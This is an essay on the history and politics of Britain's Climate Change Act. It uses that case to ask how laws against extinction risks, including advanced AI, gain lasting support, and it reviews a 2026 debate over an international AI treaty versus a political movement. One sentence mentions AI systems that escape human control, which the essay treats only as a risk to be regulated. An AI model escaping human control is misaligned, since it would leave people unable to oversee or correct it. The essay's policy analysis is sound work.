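Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) traces the Act to early 2005, when two Friends of the Earth campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, drafted a bill because they thought the government's climate plan was inadequate. Backbench MPs from the three main parties introduced it that July. Friends of the Earth's campaign for the bill, the Big Ask, won the backing of more than 100 other organisations and 412 MPs, nearly two-thirds of the Commons.

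The Labour government still thought a new law was unnecessary, but competition from the Conservatives changed its position. David Cameron became their leader in December 2005 and used climate change to improve the party's image. In September 2006 he endorsed the Big Ask and published a draft bill of his own. A former aide to David Miliband, then the environment secretary, remembered him saying that Labour could not be the only major party against the bill. According to Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, Cameron's enthusiasm also helped Miliband win over Gordon Brown, who ran the Treasury and was sceptical of legally binding targets. The government promised a bill in November 2006. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for it and five against.

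The campaigners therefore had to persuade the public, most MPs and the Treasury. Public support mattered so much because two parties were competing for it. Worries about engineered viruses or advanced AI could have the same effect if a party leader decided the issue would win votes, but campaigners cannot make a leader decide this at will.

### What the Act makes governments do

The Act sets a target for 2050, which was originally an 80 per cent cut in greenhouse gas emissions from their 1990 level. Theresa May's Conservative government raised it in 2019 to at least 100 per cent, or net zero, which means that Britain may release no more greenhouse gas than it removes. The rest of the Act is a cycle that repeats every five years:

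1. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, recommends a "carbon budget", a limit on total emissions over a five-year period.
2. Ministers propose a budget about 12 years before the period begins, after considering the science, the economy, public finances and the effect on people who struggle to pay for heating. Parliament votes on it.
3. Ministers must prepare policies that are capable of meeting the budget, but they choose the policies.
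4. The Committee reports on progress every year. Ministers must reply, but they can reject its recommendations, and they often do.

Cameron had wanted a stronger committee that could adjust the targets itself. Labour refused, so elected politicians kept control of both the targets and the means of meeting them.

Even so, the duty to plan has proved easier to enforce than the Welsh duties. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the plan for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037, was unlawful because ministers had not published enough detail on how they would meet the budget. They published a new plan in March 2023, which the court also ruled unlawful in May 2024. A judge can compare a plan with a numerical limit much more easily than with a goal such as "a resilient Wales". But the court could only tell ministers to write a better plan, and their successors did not publish a third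 until October 2025.

### What difference it has made

British emissions had fallen to about half their 1990 level by 2024, and the country met its first three carbon budgets, but the Act was not the only cause. A recession lowered emissions during the first budget period, and the pandemic lowered them during the third. European rules and the falling cost of wind power would have helped to replace coal even without the Act.

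Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021), in *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, interviewed people who had worked on the Act. The interviewees credited it with improving political debate and speeding up the shift to cleaner electricity, and saw less progress in other parts of the economy. Their testimony is useful, but many of them had helped to write the law or carry it out and had reason to think well of it.

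Eskander and Fankhauser (2020), in *Reduction in greenhouse gas emissions from national climate legislation*, studied 133 countries from 1999 to 2016. They estimated that each new climate law cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of national income by 0.78 per cent a year in its first three years and by 1.79 per cent a year after that. Countries that pass climate laws may have voters and ministers who would have cut emissions anyway, so the true effect could be smaller. The estimate also averages over many kinds of law, and Britain's climate law is unusually thorough.

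The Act also influenced legislation abroad. Only four countries had a framework climate law when it passed, and 69 do now. New Zealand, Canada and Nigeria explicitly based theirs on the British model.

### From consensus to a promise of repeal

In early 2024 Claire Coutinho, the Conservative energy secretary, described her government's commitment to the carbon budgets as "unwavering". Ward (2025) reports in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* that in October 2025 the party's new leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the whole Act if the Conservatives won a majority at the next general election. She offered nothing to replace it. Reform UK, a right-wing party that was leading in the polls at the time, had already promised to "ditch net-zero".

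Individual politicians changed their minds just as completely. The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie had written on his website that he was proud of the "landmark" Act. When a Labour MP read this out in November 2025 and asked whether he now wanted to scrap it, Bowie said he did, according to Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025).

The vote on the seventh carbon budget was the first test of the Act after Badenoch's promise. The government proposed cutting emissions to about 87 per cent below their 1990 level between 2038 and 2042, in line with the Committee's advice. MPs approved the budget by 332 votes to 94 on 24 June 2026 (Ayes and Noes, *How do MPs vote on Environment / Climate?*). Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform opposed it (Holder, 2026, *'A decisive moment'*). It was backed by 78 per cent of the MPs who voted, down from the 99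 per cent who had backed the Act in 2008.

The Act is still in force. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists Bowie's motion for repeal as scheduled in the Commons for 2 September, and Parliament's website also lists a private member's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026). Such bills rarely become law without government support. As of late October, *Climate-Related Parliamentary Votes*, a list by the campaign group VoteClimate, showed no vote on repeal.

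The present government has kept the Act but may care less about its purpose. In October the Chancellor, John Healey, announced a "new course on energy" focused on keeping bills low, according to Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026). VoteClimate's *Budget 2026* (2026) called this a sign of indifference to the climate crisis. Ministers must still publish a plan that could meet each carbon budget, and campaigners can take them to court if they do not.

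The main danger to the Act is the next general election, due by August 2029. If a party that wants repeal wins a secure majority, it could end the targets, the Committee and the duty to plan with an ordinary act of Parliament. The Act has kept policy going through a year of open opposition because its opponents are in the minority, and it has not yet been tested under a hostile government.

### How a law gains defenders

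A law can change the politics around it by giving people a reason to defend it, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) gives the classic example, the American state pension. Older Americans were not especially active in politics before pensions became generous. The money let them retire with time to spare and gave them a benefit to protect, and organisations recruited them as pensioners. When politicians proposed cuts, pensioners protested in large numbers.

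Apart from people who receive money, a law can create several kinds of defenders:

- Professions grow up around it, such as inspectors, auditors and specialist lawyers.
- Companies invest on the assumption that it will last, and would lose money if it went.
- Officials build their routines and careers on it, so repeal would disrupt their work.

Business was quick to defend the Climate Change Act. The head of the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, called it "the bedrock for investment flowing into the UK", a remark the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, quoted to MPs (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025). A company that has built a factory for wind turbine parts, for example, has a reason to support the Act because it needs continued demand for turbines. But business support did not stop the Conservatives from promising repeal. Matthew Lockwood's *The political sustainability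 of climate policy* (2013) had warned that the Act was still politically at risk, partly because this kind of feedback, in which a policy creates its own supporters, was weak.

Feedback can also create opponents. An MP told the Commons that the Act had raised energy bills and caused Britain to lose industry (Hansard, 2025). Jim Watson of University College London told Carbon Brief that expensive gas was the main cause of high bills, but few of the people who see those bills can check the cause.

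Protection from a rare disaster creates far fewer defenders than a pension does. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance each year of a pandemic that would kill a million people, and a biosecurity law halves that chance. The law saves 10,000 lives a year on average. But the country's chance of going twenty years without such a pandemic is 67 per cent without the law and 82 per cent with it, so it would probably see no such pandemic in that time either way. Even if the law did prevent one, nobody could say which million people it had saved, while its opponents, like those of Israel's commissioner, would know how it had burdened them.

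One remedy is to choose precautions that are useful every day. *How to save the world*, a European Leadership Network handbook by Kinninmont, Miotto and colleagues, quotes the biosecurity researcher Jasper Götting on defences that work against many diseases at once, such as ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air. A school with cleaner air might have fewer pupils off sick every winter, and parents would notice if the government took the lamps away. This works less well for asteroids or AI systems that escape human control, since precautions against them do little for anyone in the meantime.

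Another remedy is to rely on the people who profit from a law. If the law requires AI companies to hire outside safety auditors, the auditors will lobby to keep the requirement. But they may also lobby for audits that are easy to sell and do little for safety. The American stockpile of emergency medicines had a similar problem. For much of the 2010s, anthrax vaccines from a single well-connected company took up nearly half of the stockpile's yearly budget. Masks had no comparable advocate, and officials did not replace most of those they had handed out during the 2009 flu pandemic.

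### Whether laws change minds

A law would need fewer organised defenders if people came to agree with it because it was the law. This happens with some laws that affect daily life. Fong and colleagues (2006) surveyed Irish smokers before and after Ireland banned smoking in workplaces in 2004. The share who supported a complete ban in pubs rose from 13 to 46 per cent. The smokers had probably feared that the ban would ruin their evenings, and then found that it did not.

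People are less likely to change their minds about a policy they do not experience. In *A Public Transformed?* (2007), Soss and Schram studied the American welfare reform of 1996, which set time limits on benefits and required recipients to work. Some Democrats had hoped the stricter rules would make the public more willing to help the poor. Soss and Schram found no such change, and suggested this was because most Americans had heard a lot about welfare but had no contact with it. Laws against extinction risk would usually be even more remote. Few people would see inside a high-security laboratory. Few people in Wales know much about the Future Generations Act, even though it covers their own councils and hospitals.

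A law can also change what people think others believe without changing their own opinions. Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. Afterwards, people thought more Americans supported it, but their own views had not shifted. Such a change could still help a safety law, because a company manager who thinks everyone now accepts an inspection regime may stop resisting it.

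Forcing a law on people who have not accepted it can provoke a backlash. Ofosu and colleagues (2019) found that prejudice against gay people fell faster in American states after they legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but increased in states where it became legal only through the federal ruling. The states differed in many other ways, so the evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to seek local support even when a higher authority could impose the rule.

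In Britain, public support for clean energy has not kept every party behind the Climate Change Act. An MP told the Commons in July 2026 that 81 per cent of the public supported renewable energy, according to Westminster Brief, even as two parties campaigned to repeal the Act. People can support wind farms without supporting legally binding targets, and many voters who support both will choose a party for other reasons.

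### Global law first, or a movement first

People worried about advanced AI argued about these questions in April 2026. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty that would put the specialised chips needed for large AI systems in a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. He argued that the treaty would have to cover the whole world because an AI system that could kill everyone could do so from any country, and that closing one company or banning data centres in one city would only move the work elsewhere. Countries would have to be willing to enforce the treaty, as a last resort by destroying an illegal data centre with conventional weapons.

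The reply, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that politicians will not pass such a law unless they fear losing their seats. It cites American policies that stayed in place after public opinion turned against them. Most Americans have supported legalising marijuana since 2013, but it was still illegal under federal law when the post appeared. The embargo on Cuba was also still in place, though more Americans have opposed it than supported it since 1999. The post ends by promoting a presidential campaign for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

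These examples show that popularity is not enough to change a law, but they don't show that a movement would be enough. Marijuana legalisation has had a well-organised movement for decades, which has won in many states but hasn't changed the federal ban. The embargo fits the post's argument even less well. Congress wrote it into statute in 1996, so no president can lift it alone, and a committed minority of Cuban American voters has defended it. A law can therefore survive for decades after losing majority support if a small group cares about it much more than everyone else does.

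One commenter objected to the presidential campaign, using invented odds to argue that lobbying was clearly the better choice. In the example, lobbying an ordinary candidate who wins has a 10 per cent chance of getting a treaty accepted, while a campaign for a candidate who already supports one has a 1 per cent chance of success. The author replied that campaigners can do both, and that politicians will not take lobbying seriously until they see that voters care. On the commenter's figures, doing both raises the chance only from 10 to 10.9 per cent. The campaign would help much more if it also made the other candidates easier to persuade, as Cameron's bill did with Labour, but nobody knows how likely that is.

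Another post, *A political movement will save us from extinction*, puts mass organising first and calls for a broad coalition whose members may dislike one another. It claims that a conservative president passed the Civil Rights Act because of a movement, but the president, Lyndon Johnson, was a Democrat who supported the bill, though the movement was important.

The history of school segregation suggests that a court ruling can achieve little until public pressure helps to win a penalty that officials cannot ignore. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled that separate schools for black and white children were unconstitutional. Local officials in the South resisted, and ten years later little more than 1 per cent of black children there went to school with white children. The figure rose to about 90 per cent by the early 1970s, after a movement had helped to win the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which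 let the federal government withhold money from segregated schools, and after judges had become stricter.

The two sides in the AI dispute are closer than their titles suggest, since both want to persuade the public and differ mainly over how much to rely on elections. Yudkowsky's model is the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, for which, he writes, people "worked hard, and collected a coalition". *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website for his book with Nate Soares, argues that society will not stop the race to build superhuman AI unless people know about it.

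Elections would matter a good deal in the United States, where a treaty normally needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but they would have little influence on China's leaders, who do not depend on voters. The nuclear precedent is more hopeful, because the Soviet Union cooperated out of fear of nuclear war, without pressure from an electorate. A treaty on AI would probably need a similar fear among a few governments, and enough public support in democracies to get it ratified.

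In their handbook, Kinninmont and colleagues list six kinds of work, including campaigning, building coalitions and "crafting institutions", and describe how one can lead to another. For example, concern for future generations began as an idea, coalitions wrote it into laws and budgets, and people can now sue under those laws. People who had negotiated treaties and peace agreements said that a formal agreement is "just the beginning of the journey". But the handbook gives little guidance on how a small organisation should divide its time, and it offers examples rather than tests of what works.

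Friends of the Earth spent three years building support for the Climate Change Act, and more than a decade later it was one of the groups that took the government to court for breaking the Act.
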